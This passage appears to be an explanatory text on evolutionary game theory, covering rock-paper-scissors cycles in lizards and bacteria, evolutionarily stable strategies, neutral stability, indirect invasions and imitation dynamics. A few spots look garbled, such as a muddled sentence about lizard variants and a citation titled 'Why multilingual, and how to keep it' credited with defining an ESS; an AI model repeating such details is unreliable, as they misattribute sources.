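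In simulated populations of 100 lizards, the model with three variants lost at least one within 1,000 generations in 91 per cent of runs. This happened in only 3 per cent of runs with two variants and 40 per cent of the carriers of the blue variant turning yellow. The three-variant model also produced cycles of 44 generations, far longer than the five years seen in nature, while one version of the two-variant model produced cycles of six generations. The lizards are therefore good evidence that success depends on frequency in a circular way, but poor evidence for the replicator equation itself, because yellow males do not reliably father yellow sons. The payoffs that Friedman and colleagues estimated have the same weakness, because their model also assumes three variants.

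### Bacteria

Three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* come closer to faithful copying. One produces a toxin that kills the second, sensitive strain but not the third, resistant one. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant strain because resistance interferes with the uptake of nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the producer because making the toxin slows growth more than resistance does. In liquid culture, the resistant strain grew at 0.59 times the rate of the sensitive strain and 1.91 times that of the producer.

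Biologists grew all three together in shaken flasks, where any cell could meet any other, and on the surface of plates, where cells met only their neighbours. Every day they moved a sample to fresh medium, using a velvet-covered stamp for the plates to preserve the spatial pattern of the colonies. They ran three replicates of each treatment for a week, or about 66 generations.

All three strains survived on the plates, in patches whose borders shifted as one strain advanced into another. In the flasks, the sensitive strain and the producer both fell below the level of detection, leaving only the resistant strain. Growing on a surface instead of in liquid might have caused the difference, so the biologists also stamped some plates several times at different angles to scramble the pattern. These plates gave the same result as the flasks. The shaken flask best matches the random pairing of the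 replicator equation, and there the population did not complete even one cycle. The biologists had to stop the experiment after a week because new resistant mutants were arising from the sensitive strain, so it cannot show how long coexistence on the plates would have lasted.

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, asked how much mixing destroys coexistence. They simulated three species on a grid, where individuals kill neighbours of the species they beat, reproduce into empty sites and swap places. Without spatial structure, their model spirals outwards like the game with b = 0.55. On the grid, all three species survived as long as individuals moved slowly, forming rotating spiral waves that grew with mobility. When a typical individual explored more than about 0.045 per cent of the total area per generation,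 the spirals outgrew the grid and only one species survived, with each equally likely to do so.

For bacteria on a plate 10 centimetres across, Reichenbach and colleagues put the threshold at about 500 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* can exceed 1,000 in very soft agar, but firmer agar slows it considerably. The researchers therefore proposed repeating the experiment on agar of different firmness, where coexistence should give way to a single strain as the agar gets softer.

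## When can a strategy keep out every rare mutant?

Finding out whether a population recovers from a small disturbance normally requires working out how the share of each strategy changes over time. The test for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) uses only the payoff matrix. A resident strategy passes if it earns more than any single mutant strategy whenever that mutant is rare enough. Because mutants can play mixed strategies, there are infinitely many to check, even in a game with two pure strategies.

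### Three forms of the definition

Let p be the resident strategy and q the mutant, and write q·Ap for what q earns on average against p. In its original form, the definition consists of two conditions, which must hold for every q other than p:

- Equilibrium condition: q earns no more against p than p does against itself, so q·Ap ≤ p·Ap.
- Stability condition: if q and p earn the same against p, then p does better against q than q does against itself, so p·Aq > q·Aq.

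The equilibrium condition makes p a Nash equilibrium. The stability condition matters only for mutants that tie with the resident, meaning they do as well against p as p does against itself. A rare mutant meets mostly residents, so its meetings with other mutants can decide the outcome only when there is a tie. A strict equilibrium allows no ties, so it is always an ESS.

Another form of the definition asks how rare the mutant has to be. If mutants make up a share ε of the population, the resident's payoff exceeds the mutant's by

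(1 − ε)(p·Ap − q·Ap) + ε(p·Aq − q·Aq).

An ESS has a positive invasion barrier against every mutant, meaning a mutant share below which this difference is positive. When ε is very small, the first bracket determines the sign of the difference unless that bracket is zero, in which case the second bracket determines it. A barrier therefore exists exactly when the two payoff conditions hold.

The last form, local superiority, compares the resident's payoff with the population average. Let x be the population state that contains a share ε of mutants. The average payoff x·Ax lies between the resident's payoff p·Ax and the mutant's, so the resident earns more than the mutant exactly when p·Ax > x·Ax. An ESS is a strategy that earns more than the average in every nearby state. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, proved that the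 three forms are equivalent.

Hawk–Dove shows how they work. Against residents who play Hawk one time in three, every strategy earns 2/3, so every mutant ties and the stability condition has to decide. In a population that plays Hawk with probability h, the resident strategy earns

⅓(2 − 4h) + ⅔(1 − h) = 4/3 − 2h,

and the average payoff is 1 − 3h². The resident's advantage over the average is therefore

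4/3 − 2h − (1 − 3h²) = 3(h − ⅓)².

This is positive for every h except one third, so one third is an ESS. Because the advantage does not depend on h being close to one third, the residents outperform any mutant, however large the mutant's share.

### Invasion barriers in the stag hunt

Barriers are usually lower than that. In a stag hunt, two hunters separately choose whether to hunt stag, which takes both of them to catch, or hare, which either can catch alone.

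| | against Stag | against Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 3 |

If a share ε of Hare hunters enters a population of Stag hunters, Stag earns 4(1 − ε) and Hare earns 3, so Stag earns more as long as ε is below one quarter. If a share ε of Stag hunters enters a population of Hare hunters, Stag earns 4ε and Hare still earns 3, so Hare earns more as long as ε is below three quarters. Both strategies are therefore ESSs. A population of Stag hunters earns more per hunter than a population of Hare hunters, 4 against 3, but a third as many newcomers can displace it.

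A mutant that hunts hare only half the time reduces the frequency of Stag half as much as a pure Hare hunter would. Such mutants would have to make up half the population to do better than the resident Stag hunters. A mutant that behaves mostly like the residents mixes their strategy with that of a more extreme mutant, so the extreme mutants set the lowest barrier. In any game with finitely many pure strategies, one barrier is therefore low enough to work against all mutants. *Why multilingual, and how to keep it* defines an ESS as a strategy with such a barrier.

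The stag hunt has a third symmetric equilibrium, in which hunters choose Stag three quarters of the time and every strategy earns 3. It is not an ESS, because mutants who always hunt stag earn 4 against one another, while the resident earns 3.75 against them.

### Stability under the replicator equation

Every ESS is an asymptotically stable state of the replicator equation. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund's proof uses a weighted product of the shares,

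x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ,

which is largest when the population state equals p. The replicator equation makes this product grow at the rate p·Ax − x·Ax. By local superiority, that rate is positive near an ESS, so the product rises until the population reaches p. In Hawk–Dove the product is h^(1/3) × (1 − h)^(2/3), and its growth rate is the resident's advantage, 3(h − ⅓)². If an ESS uses all the pure strategies, the rate is positive everywhere, and the population reaches the ESS from any start that includes every type.

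Taylor and Jonker had already proved the result for a regular ESS, one in which every unused strategy earns strictly less than those in use. They considered this a mild restriction, because the slightest change in the payoffs is enough to remove the exceptions.

In discrete time, an ESS can be unstable if the background payoff, c, is too small, because a smaller c makes the steps longer. When a win in rock–paper–scissors pays 2 and a loss −1, the equal mixture is an ESS. Near it, the population spirals inwards if c is above 2, but outwards if c is between 1 and 2. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) discusses a theorem by Weissing that an ESS that uses every pure strategy attracts the population in discrete time if the steps are short enough.

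The converse fails, because a state can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS. *Evolutionary games on graphs* illustrates this with a game that goes back to Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980):

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| **Strategy 2** | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| **Strategy 3** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When the three shares are equal, each strategy earns 2/3. After a small disturbance, the population spirals back to this equilibrium. Each circuit takes about 13 units of time and reduces the distance by about 99 per cent. But a mutant that always plays strategy 1 also earns 2/3 against the equal mixture. Against other mutants it earns 0, while the mixture earns (0 − 3 − 1)/3 = −4/3, so the mixture fails the stability condition.

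The two tests disagree because they describe different populations. If every resident mixes the three strategies equally, mutants who always play strategy 1 displace them. If each individual uses one pure strategy all its life, extra users of strategy 1 also upset the balance between the other two. If the shares become 40, 30 and 30 per cent, strategy 1 earns 0.6, more than the average of 0.48, and spreads, while strategy 2 earns only 0.3 and declines. But strategy 1 gains only from meeting strategy 2, and it loses to strategy 3. Its share peaks at about 43 per cent, and then the population spirals back to equal shares.

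The game has two stable states, but the ESS test identifies only one of them, strategy 1 by itself. *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (2012) describes the same arrangement in a repeated prisoner's dilemma played in groups. No rare mutant can invade a population of defectors, but for some payoffs all three strategies can also coexist in a stable mixture. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund also found stable equilibria that are not ESSs in the hypercycle, a model of self-copying molecules. With four types, the stable equilibrium is never an ESS. With three, it is an ESS only if the square roots of the three strengths of help could be the sides of a triangle, which rules out strengths of 1, 1 and 5, for example.

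Taylor and Jonker explained the discrepancy with their own example, in which a group of newcomers earned more than the residents but could not spread. Each newcomer used either strategy 1 or strategy 2, in the ratio 18 to 17. Users of strategy 2 earned much more than users of strategy 1, so the ratio changed at once and the group lost the mix that had made it successful. To keep its advantage, the group would have had to transfer reproductive success from one type to the other, which Taylor and Jonker called concerted action. An individual that mixes the two strategies needs no such transfer, because its offspring inherit the whole mixture.

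### Several mutants at once

Hofbauer and Sigmund report Ross Cressman's theorem that a strategy is an ESS if and only if it is strongly stable. Consider a population with any number of types, pure or mixed, some combination of which would produce the strategy p on average. The strategy p is strongly stable if, for every such set of types, the population's average strategy returns to p whenever it starts close enough. The equal mixture in Zeeman's game is not strongly stable, because when the only types are the mixture itself and strategy 1, the average strategy moves away from the mixture.

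The theorem extends the ESS test, which considers one mutant at a time, to several mutants together. It guarantees that the population's average behaviour recovers, though some mutants may still increase. Suppose that 90 per cent of a Hawk–Dove population plays the stable mix, which is Hawk one third of the time, while 1 per cent always plays Hawk and 9 per cent always plays Dove. The population as a whole then plays Hawk 31 per cent of the time, and the pure Hawks earn 0.76 while the residents earn 0.71. The pure Hawks increase to 2.8 per cent and the pure Doves fall to 5.6 per cent. The population then plays Hawk one third of the time again, with both mutants still present.

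Taylor and Jonker thought stability under the replicator equation was the correct criterion for populations in which every individual has a fixed pure strategy. They still expected biologists to keep using the ESS. It requires no assumption about how payoff turns into growth, and many games in the biological literature had only two pure strategies, in which case the two tests agree. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that in games of common interest, with any number of strategies, the ESSs are also exactly the asymptotically stable states.

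### Games with no ESS, one or several

Unlike a symmetric Nash equilibrium, an ESS need not exist. In *The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2008), Etessami and Lochbihler use a version of rock–paper–scissors in which a win has a payoff of 1, a loss −1 and a tie *a*. The equal mixture earns *a*/3 against any opponent, and a pure strategy earns *a* against itself.

- If a is negative, the equal mixture is the only ESS.
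- If a is between 0 and 1, inclusive, there is no ESS. When a is above 0, mutants who always play Rock do better against one another than the mixture does against them. When a is 0, they do equally well.
- If a is greater than 1, Rock, Paper and Scissors are all ESSs, because it pays more to tie with the residents than to beat them.

The support of an ESS, meaning the set of pure strategies it uses, cannot contain the support of another ESS of the same game. Suppose that p is an ESS and that a different strategy q uses only pure strategies that p also uses. These all earn the same against p, so q earns as much against p as p does. The stability condition then requires p to earn more against q than q earns against itself. q is therefore not a best reply to itself, so it is not an equilibrium and cannot be an ESS. It follows that an ESS that uses every pure strategy is the only ESS of its game.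 In the stag hunt, Stag is an ESS, so the equilibrium in which hunters mix Stag and Hare cannot be one.

### Contests between owners and intruders

So far, the animals in a Hawk–Dove contest have been interchangeable. Suppose instead that one owns the territory and the other is an intruder, that both know their roles, and that each animal is equally often in either role. A strategy now specifies an action for each role, such as "Hawk as owner, Dove as intruder". Animals that follow this rule never injure one another and earn an average of 1. Hawk and Dove are each the only best reply to the other, so the rule is a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS. The opposite rule, under which intruders play Hawk and owners play Dove, is an ESS for the same reason. These two rules are the pure equilibria of Hawk–Dove, which the animals could not use when they had no roles to tell them apart.

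Playing Hawk one time in three in both roles is no longer an ESS. Against residents who do this, a mutant that follows the owner rule earns 2/3, the same as a resident does. Against another mutant, it earns 1, while a resident earns only 1/3.

Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that no mixed equilibrium is an ESS when the players have distinguishable roles. Suppose that residents mix two actions as owners, and that a mutant always chooses one of those actions as an owner but behaves like a resident as an intruder. The mutant earns the same as a resident against residents. It also earns the same against other mutants, because an owner never meets another owner and every intruder behaves like a resident. The stability condition requires the resident to do strictly better against mutants, so the resident strategy is not an ESS. The same argument rules out any pure equilibrium in which another action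 would do equally well in one of the roles, which leaves only strict equilibria.

If the roles belong to separate populations, such as hosts and parasites, mutants in the same population never play against one another. Hofbauer and Sigmund conclude that the usual interpretation of evolutionary stability makes little sense here. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) reviews several replacement definitions. Some are equivalent, while others differ in how they correspond to rest points of the replicator equation. Under the replicator equation for two populations, a state is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium, which agrees with Selten's theorem.

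### How hard is it to find an ESS?

In a small game, one can look for ESSs by checking every possible support. The number of supports roughly doubles with each added strategy, from 7 with three strategies to more than a billion with thirty. Computer scientists have therefore asked whether a fundamentally faster method exists.

Etessami and Lochbihler found strong evidence that no fast method can decide whether a game has an ESS, by translating a famously hard problem into a game. Take a network of people and a number k. The game has one strategy for each person, which earns 1 against the strategies of that person's acquaintances and 0 against itself and the strategies of strangers. A mutant that mixes equally over a group of d people who all know one another therefore earns (d − 1)/d against itself. The game also has a resident strategy that ties with all of these strategies in its own population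 and earns (k − 1)/k against each of them. The resident fails to be an ESS exactly when the network contains k people who all know one another. Two more strategies are included so that the game has no other ESS. A fast method for deciding whether a game has an ESS could therefore also be used to check quickly whether a network contains such a group, and no one knows how to do that quickly for large networks.

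Even checking whether a given strategy is an ESS is hard. A single successful mutant proves that it is not, but no known type of short proof can show, in every game, that all mutants fail. Avramopoulos (2015) showed in *On the computational complexity of evolution* that checking is just as hard in games of common interest. In these games, the ESSs are the asymptotically stable states of the replicator equation, so recognising those states is equally hard.

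Deciding whether an ESS exists combines the search for a candidate with the search for a mutant that defeats it. Conitzer (2018), in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that ask whether some choice works against every possible response. Finding a Nash equilibrium is easier as far as anyone knows, partly because a candidate is easy to check. Conitzer found this ironic, because evolutionary game theory is often taken to explain how a simple process could reach an equilibrium. Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, extended the analysis to encounters between more than two players and obtained corresponding results for problems about real numbers.

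These results concern the worst case. Conitzer cautioned that the games people study in practice may have a structure that makes their ESSs easy to find. A candidate for a regular ESS can be checked quickly, but Etessami and Lochbihler showed that deciding whether a game has one is still hard. In *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide*, Melissourgos and Spirakis (2017) found that the difficulty does not depend on exact payoff values, because the problem stays hard when payoffs change arbitrarily within certain intervals. They also cited a result that large games with random, independent payoffs almost always have an ESS. The computational difficulty hardly matters for the two- and three-strategy games common in biology. It matters more to anyone who simulates a game with hundreds of strategies and hopes the population will reach an ESS, because no fast simulation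 can be expected to reach one in every game that has one.

### Reaching an ESS and staying there

The ESS test starts with a population that already uses the strategy, so passing it doesn't show that a population would ever reach that strategy. Stag is an ESS, but rare Stag mutants cannot take over a population of Hare hunters, because selection removes them before they reach three quarters of the population. For continuous traits, such as body size, Apaloo, Brown and Vincent (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory: ESS, convergence stability, and NIS*, treat resistance to invasion and the ability to attract a population from nearby as separate properties, and a strategy can have either without the other.

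The test also assumes that mutants are rare when they arrive. If 30 per cent of a Stag population is suddenly replaced by Hare hunters, perhaps because two groups merge, Stag earns 2.8 and Hare earns 3. Stag then dies out, even though it is an ESS. Smaller groups can have the same effect if each arrives before selection has removed the last. Under the replicator equation, the share of Hare hunters takes about 1.1 units of time to fall from 10 to 5 per cent, but twice as long to fall from 20 to 10, because selection against them weakens near the barrier. Three groups of Hare hunters, each making up a tenth of the population on arrival, would die out if they came separately, but would together reach 27 per cent if they came in quick succession.

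## What happens when a mutant does exactly as well as the residents?

An ESS must outperform every rare mutant, even one that earns as much against residents as residents earn against each other. Biologists call such a mutant neutral if it also earns as much against other mutants as residents do. Selection neither removes nor favours a neutral mutant, so a strategy that allows one is not an ESS.

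Neutral stability is a weaker property that allows these ties. A strategy p is neutrally stable if it is an equilibrium and if, for every mutant q that ties with it in the sense that q·Ap = p·Ap,

p·Aq ≥ q·Aq.

No rare mutant can do better than a neutrally stable resident, though some may do equally well. The ESS definition has > where the definition of neutral stability has ≥.

Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, examined what neutral stability guarantees under the replicator equation. If individuals meet in pairs, a population at a neutrally stable strategy stays close to it after a small enough disturbance but need not return, as in the closed loops of rock–paper–scissors with equal wins and losses. This is because the weighted product of shares from the previous section, which rises near an ESS, may stay constant near a neutrally stable strategy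 but cannot fall. The guarantee depends on pairwise meetings. Bomze and Weibull gave an example from a more general setting in which even an ESS does not keep small disturbances small.

### Why ties are common

A strategy is often a plan for many situations, and two plans that differ only in situations that never arise earn exactly the same payoff, so exact ties don't require an unlikely coincidence. *But some neutrally stable strategies are more neutrally stable than others* notes that games with several successive moves typically have no ESS, although they may have neutrally stable strategies.

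Take a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat for ten rounds. In each round, a player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose that the population contains only three strategies: Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The total payoffs are:

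| | against Tit-for-Tat | against Always Cooperate | against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Always Defect** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate differ only in how they respond to defection. Without defectors, both earn 30 and every mixture of them is a rest point. If a share y of the population always cooperates and the rest play Tit-for-Tat, a rare defector earns

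14(1 − y) + 50y = 14 + 36y.

This is less than 30 as long as y is below four ninths, and all those mixtures are neutrally stable. At exactly four ninths, a defector ties with the residents but earns 10 against another defector, while the residents average 5 against a defector. That mixture is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is not neutrally stable.

Now suppose that 70 per cent of the population plays Tit-for-Tat and 30 per cent always cooperates, and that defectors replace one in twenty of each group. The defectors earn less than the others and die out. Until they do, each meeting with a defector gives a Tit-for-Tat player a payoff of 9 and an unconditional cooperator 0, so Tit-for-Tat's share grows relative to that of Always Cooperate. The population ends up with about 72 per cent Tit-for-Tat and 28 per cent Always Cooperate, and selection does not restore the original mixture.

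### How drift opens the door to defectors

Under the replicator equation, a population without defectors stays at whatever mixture it has. But in a finite population, some individuals leave more offspring than others by chance, so the mixture changes over time. This change, called drift, can look like selection, so experiments on selection need a control group in which parents are chosen at random.

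Suppose a single unconditional cooperator appears among 899 Tit-for-Tat players. Selection does not act on the difference, so the expected number of unconditional cooperators stays at one. Their line must eventually die out or reach 400, four ninths of the population. For the expected number to stay at one, the chance of reaching 400 must be about one in 400. This chance is small for any one mutant, but new mutants keep appearing.

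Once y exceeds four ninths, a rare defector earns more than the residents and can invade, but it does not necessarily take over. Suppose 70 per cent of the population always cooperates when a few defectors arrive. Under the replicator equation, the defectors rise to about half the population, while the share of unconditional cooperators falls much faster than that of Tit-for-Tat. Eventually the defectors have too few unconditional cooperators left to exploit, and they die out. About 89 per cent of the population then plays Tit-for-Tat and 11 per cent always cooperates, so the population is more resistant to defectors than it was before the invasion.

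Defection takes over if the share of defectors plus twice the share of unconditional cooperators is more than sixteen times the share of Tit-for-Tat. A handful of defectors can therefore take over only if unconditional cooperators have already drifted above eight ninths of the population. In our population of 900, the descendants of a single unconditional cooperator have about one chance in 800 of reaching that share. With only these three strategies, cooperation is hard to restore, because Always Defect is a strict equilibrium and Tit-for-Tat can spread among defectors only if it starts with more than one seventeenth of the population.

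### Sets of equilibria

In other games, drift does no such harm. An example is the Hawk–Dove population from the previous section in which some animals always play Hawk, some always play Dove, and the rest, here called Mixers, play Hawk one third of the time. If the shares of Hawks, Doves and Mixers are h, d and m, a randomly drawn opponent plays Hawk with probability

H = h + m/3.

Each type's payoff depends on the shares only through H, and all three types earn 2/3 when H is one third. H is one third in a population of Mixers, in a population of one third Hawks and two thirds Doves, and in every mixture of the two, such as 20 per cent Hawks, 40 per cent Doves and 40 per cent Mixers. These states form a line along which the population can drift.

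Any newcomer would also earn 2/3 at every point on this line, so drift along it never gives a newcomer an advantage. If something pushes the population off the line, selection brings it back, though often to a different point.

B. Thomas introduced a concept for such cases in *On evolutionarily stable sets* (1985). An evolutionarily stable set, or ES set, is a set G of equilibria with the following property. If a strategy x outside G earns as much against some member p as p earns against itself, then p does strictly better against x than x does against itself:

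p·Ax > x·Ax.

Ties within the set are therefore harmless, while the full ESS test applies to strategies outside it. An ESS is an ES set with one member. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that every member of an ES set is neutrally stable and that the set as a whole is asymptotically stable, though a disturbed population may return to a different member. Balkenborg and Schlag (2001), in *Evolutionarily stable sets*, showed that a game has only finitely many of these sets.

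The neutrally stable mixtures of Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate also form a line of equilibria, but they are not an ES set. A mixture in which half the population always cooperates lies just outside the line. Players from this mixture and from those on the line all earn 30, whichever of them they meet. Since the outside mixture does no worse than those on the line, any ES set containing them would have to contain it too. But a defector would earn 32 against it, so it is not an equilibrium and cannot belong to an ES set. Therefore, no ES set can include Tit-for-Tat.

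Balkenborg and Schlag's *On the Interpretation of Evolutionary Stable Sets* describes a set as stable if, after a small mutation in a population playing any strategy in the set, no mutant spreads and mutants from outside the set die out. The same definition of "small" must work for every resident and every mutant. The line of Hawks, Doves and Mixers meets this requirement, but the line in the repeated game does not. There, defectors must make up 94 per cent of the population to earn more than pure Tit-for-Tat, but only 26 per cent if 40 per cent of the residents always cooperate, and 3 per cent if 44 per cent do. The threshold falls to zero when the share of residents who always cooperate reaches four ninths, so no single threshold protects the whole line.

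### Indirect invasions in repeated games

Always Defect cannot invade Tit-for-Tat directly, but it can once enough players have switched to Always Cooperate. Matthijs van Veelen named this an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant enters by drift and gives another mutant an advantage. There may be several neutral mutants in a row, each neutral relative to the strategy before it. A strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no such chain leads to a mutant with an advantage. In *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012), van Veelen proved that a strategy is robust exactly when it forms an ES set together with all the neutral mutants that drift could reach from it. Mixer meets this condition, unlike Tit-for-Tat.

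Perhaps some cleverer strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would pass. To find out, we have to allow every possible strategy, and a game of exactly ten rounds is then unsuitable. A mutant that plays Tit-for-Tat but defects in the last round earns 32 against Tit-for-Tat, so Tit-for-Tat is not even an equilibrium. Once everyone defects in round ten, defecting in round nine earns more, and so on back to the first round. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore leave the length uncertain, with a fixed probability δ that another round follows. If δ is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and the numbers in the table above stay the same but become expected payoffs.

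With an uncertain number of rounds, the game has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies but no ESS. García and van Veelen proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that none of its equilibria is robust when δ is large enough. An equilibrium with cooperation needs a threat to deter defection, usually the threat of defecting in return. In *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025), Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues point out that nobody carries out this threat while the population is at the equilibrium. A mutant that has lost the ability to punish is therefore neutral, and if it becomes common, it leaves the population open to exploitation.

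Drift can also lead a population out of universal defection. Suspicious Tit-for-Tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among defectors it always defects, so it is a neutral mutant of Always Defect, but it returns cooperation if its partner starts. García and van Veelen give the example of a strategy that benefits from this by cooperating in the first two rounds and copying its partner from then on. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, it earns 27 against Suspicious Tit-for-Tat and 8.1 against Always Defect, while the residents earn 10. It can therefore invade once Suspicious Tit-for-Tat makes up a little over a tenth of the population. That takes less drift than defectors need to invade Tit-for-Tat, where the threshold is four ninths.

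García and van Veelen checked these predictions in simulated populations. They represented strategies as finite automata, machines that change state in response to the partner's actions and cooperate or defect depending on their current state. Mutations could add, remove or change states, with no limit on the number of states, so any finite automaton could eventually appear. In populations of 512 and 1,024 that began with everyone defecting, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed.

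García and van Veelen checked whether a strategy was an equilibrium by computing the best possible reply to it and comparing payoffs. The large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. These percentages depend partly on the definition of a departure. García and van Veelen treated a population as using a single strategy if at least 90 per cent of its members used it. With a much higher threshold, brief appearances of unsuccessful mutants would also have counted as departures.

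They concluded that more sophisticated strategies cannot end the cycles, and that the supply of mutants matters more for how much cooperation evolves. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, had found evidence that mutation matters when they dropped the usual assumption that a mutant is equally likely to use any strategy. Less cooperation evolved under other plausible patterns of mutation, both in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game where players can pay to punish those who do not contribute to a common good.

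Models with only a few strategies can make cooperation look more stable than it is, because they may leave out the mutant that would let defectors invade. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a cooperative equilibrium that remains stable when mutation is added to the replicator equation, but acknowledges that this stability is partly due to the restricted set of strategies.

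A small payoff penalty for complexity can also break ties. Among defectors, Suspicious Tit-for-Tat behaves just like Always Defect, but it is no longer neutral because it incurs a penalty for keeping track of its partner's moves. In *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), van Veelen and García showed that Always Defect then has an invasion barrier that holds against all mutants, while the more cooperative equilibria remain vulnerable to indirect invasion. The penalty also makes Tit-for-Tat less stable, since Always Cooperate is simpler and can now invade it directly instead of only drifting in.

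In Graser and colleagues' model, players can leave a partner and find another. Tit-for-Tat is then no longer an equilibrium, because a mutant can defect in the first round, leave and do the same to the next partner. Cooperative equilibria still exist, but in them players have to begin each partnership with one or more rounds of defection. All of these equilibria remain open to indirect invasion.

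Even so, in simulated populations of 100, average cooperation was 42 per cent higher with the option to leave, although the figure depends on the range of benefits and continuation probabilities included. One reason is that leaving gives populations another way to escape universal defection. A mutant that defects and then leaves is neutral among defectors. Once this mutant is common, a strategy that defects in the first round, stays, and cooperates if its partner has also stayed can invade. Unlike the route through Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, this one works even when partnerships are unlikely to last.

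### The secret handshake

Drift can also help a population leave a bad equilibrium in a game that is played only once. In the stag hunt, rare Stag hunters cannot displace Hare hunters, even though a population of Stag hunters would earn more. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Arthur Robson described a mutant that can. It sends a signal that has no effect on payoffs, such as a gesture, and uses a strategy Robson called a secret handshake, hunting stag with anyone who sends the same signal and hare with everyone else.

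The mutant hunts hare against residents and earns 3, as they do, but it earns 4 against other mutants. If mutants make up a share μ of the population, they earn 3 + μ on average, while residents still earn 3. The mutants therefore have an advantage at any share, so Hare, which was an ESS when nobody could signal, is no longer even neutrally stable. While the mutants are very rare, however, their advantage is so small that luck largely determines whether they survive.

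The handshake works only if the residents do not already use the signal. Suppose that a share β of the population consists of Hare hunters who happen to send it. The mutants try to hunt stag with them and earn nothing, which changes the mutants' advantage to

μ − 3β.

If 10 per cent of the population are such Hare hunters, the mutants do better only when they exceed 30 per cent. But Hare hunters who ignore signals earn the same whichever signal they send, so β can drift. In a finite population, β can fall to zero by chance, which makes the signal available to the mutants.

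Game theorists call such signals cheap talk. As *Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals* explains, sending them does not lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything, and they cannot be verified. Whether the handshake lasts therefore depends on whether a mutant can gain by abusing it. In the stag hunt, a mutant that gives the signal and then hunts hare does worse, earning 3 among signallers who earn 4. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the handshake can bring cooperation into a population of defectors, but a mutant that gives the signal and defects can then invade, because it earns 5 while signallers who cooperate with one another earn 3.

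## What if agents switch strategies instead of reproducing?

In the models so far, a strategy spreads because its users leave more offspring. Strategies can also spread without births or deaths, as when drivers change their route to work. Sandholm recounts that economists first adopted the biologists' models, in which agents are born with their strategies, and then realised that models of essentially the same form could describe people making decisions. Such a model needs a rule for when and how an agent changes strategy.

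### Revision protocols and the mean dynamic

A revision protocol gives the rate ρᵢⱼ at which an agent using strategy i switches to strategy j, given the current payoffs and shares. In *Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Game Theory*, each agent has an alarm clock that rings at random times, and the agent may switch only when it rings. In *An Introduction to ABED*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2018) divide a revision into three steps: the agent selects candidate strategies, determines their payoffs and chooses among them.

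The usual protocols assume that agents reconsider their strategies only occasionally (inertia) and respond to current conditions without forecasting what others will do (myopia). Inertia makes myopia reasonable, because when few agents switch at a time, a strategy with a high payoff now will probably still have one soon.

In a population of N agents, Nxᵢ use strategy i, and each of them switches to j at the rate ρᵢⱼ. In a short time dt, about Nxᵢρᵢⱼ dt agents therefore move from i to j. Adding the arrivals at strategy i, subtracting the departures and dividing by N dt gives the mean dynamic:

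dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ,

where both sums run over the other strategies. In Hawk–Dove, the share of Hawks changes at the rate

dh/dt = (1 − h) × (rate at which a Dove turns Hawk) − h × (rate at which a Hawk turns Dove).

The share is at rest when the two flows are equal, even if individual agents are still switching.

### Imitation in proportion to the payoff gap

Let πᵢ be the expected payoff of strategy i at the current state, previously written (Ax)ᵢ, and let [z]₊ equal z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Under pairwise proportional imitation, a revising agent observes one randomly chosen member of the population. If that agent earns more, the reviser copies it with a probability proportional to the difference:

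ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[πⱼ − πᵢ]₊.

The factor xⱼ is the chance of observing a user of strategy j, so the reviser does not need to know the shares. The mean dynamic is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ([πᵢ − πⱼ]₊ − [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊) = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ) = xᵢ(πᵢ − x·Ax).

This is exactly the replicator equation derived earlier from births and deaths. When 10 per cent of a population are Hawks, Hawks earn 1.6 and Doves earn 0.9. A Dove observes a Hawk one time in ten and the payoff gap is 0.7, so each Dove switches at a rate of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Doves make up 90 per cent of the population, so the share of Hawks rises at a rate of 0.9 × 0.07 = 0.063.

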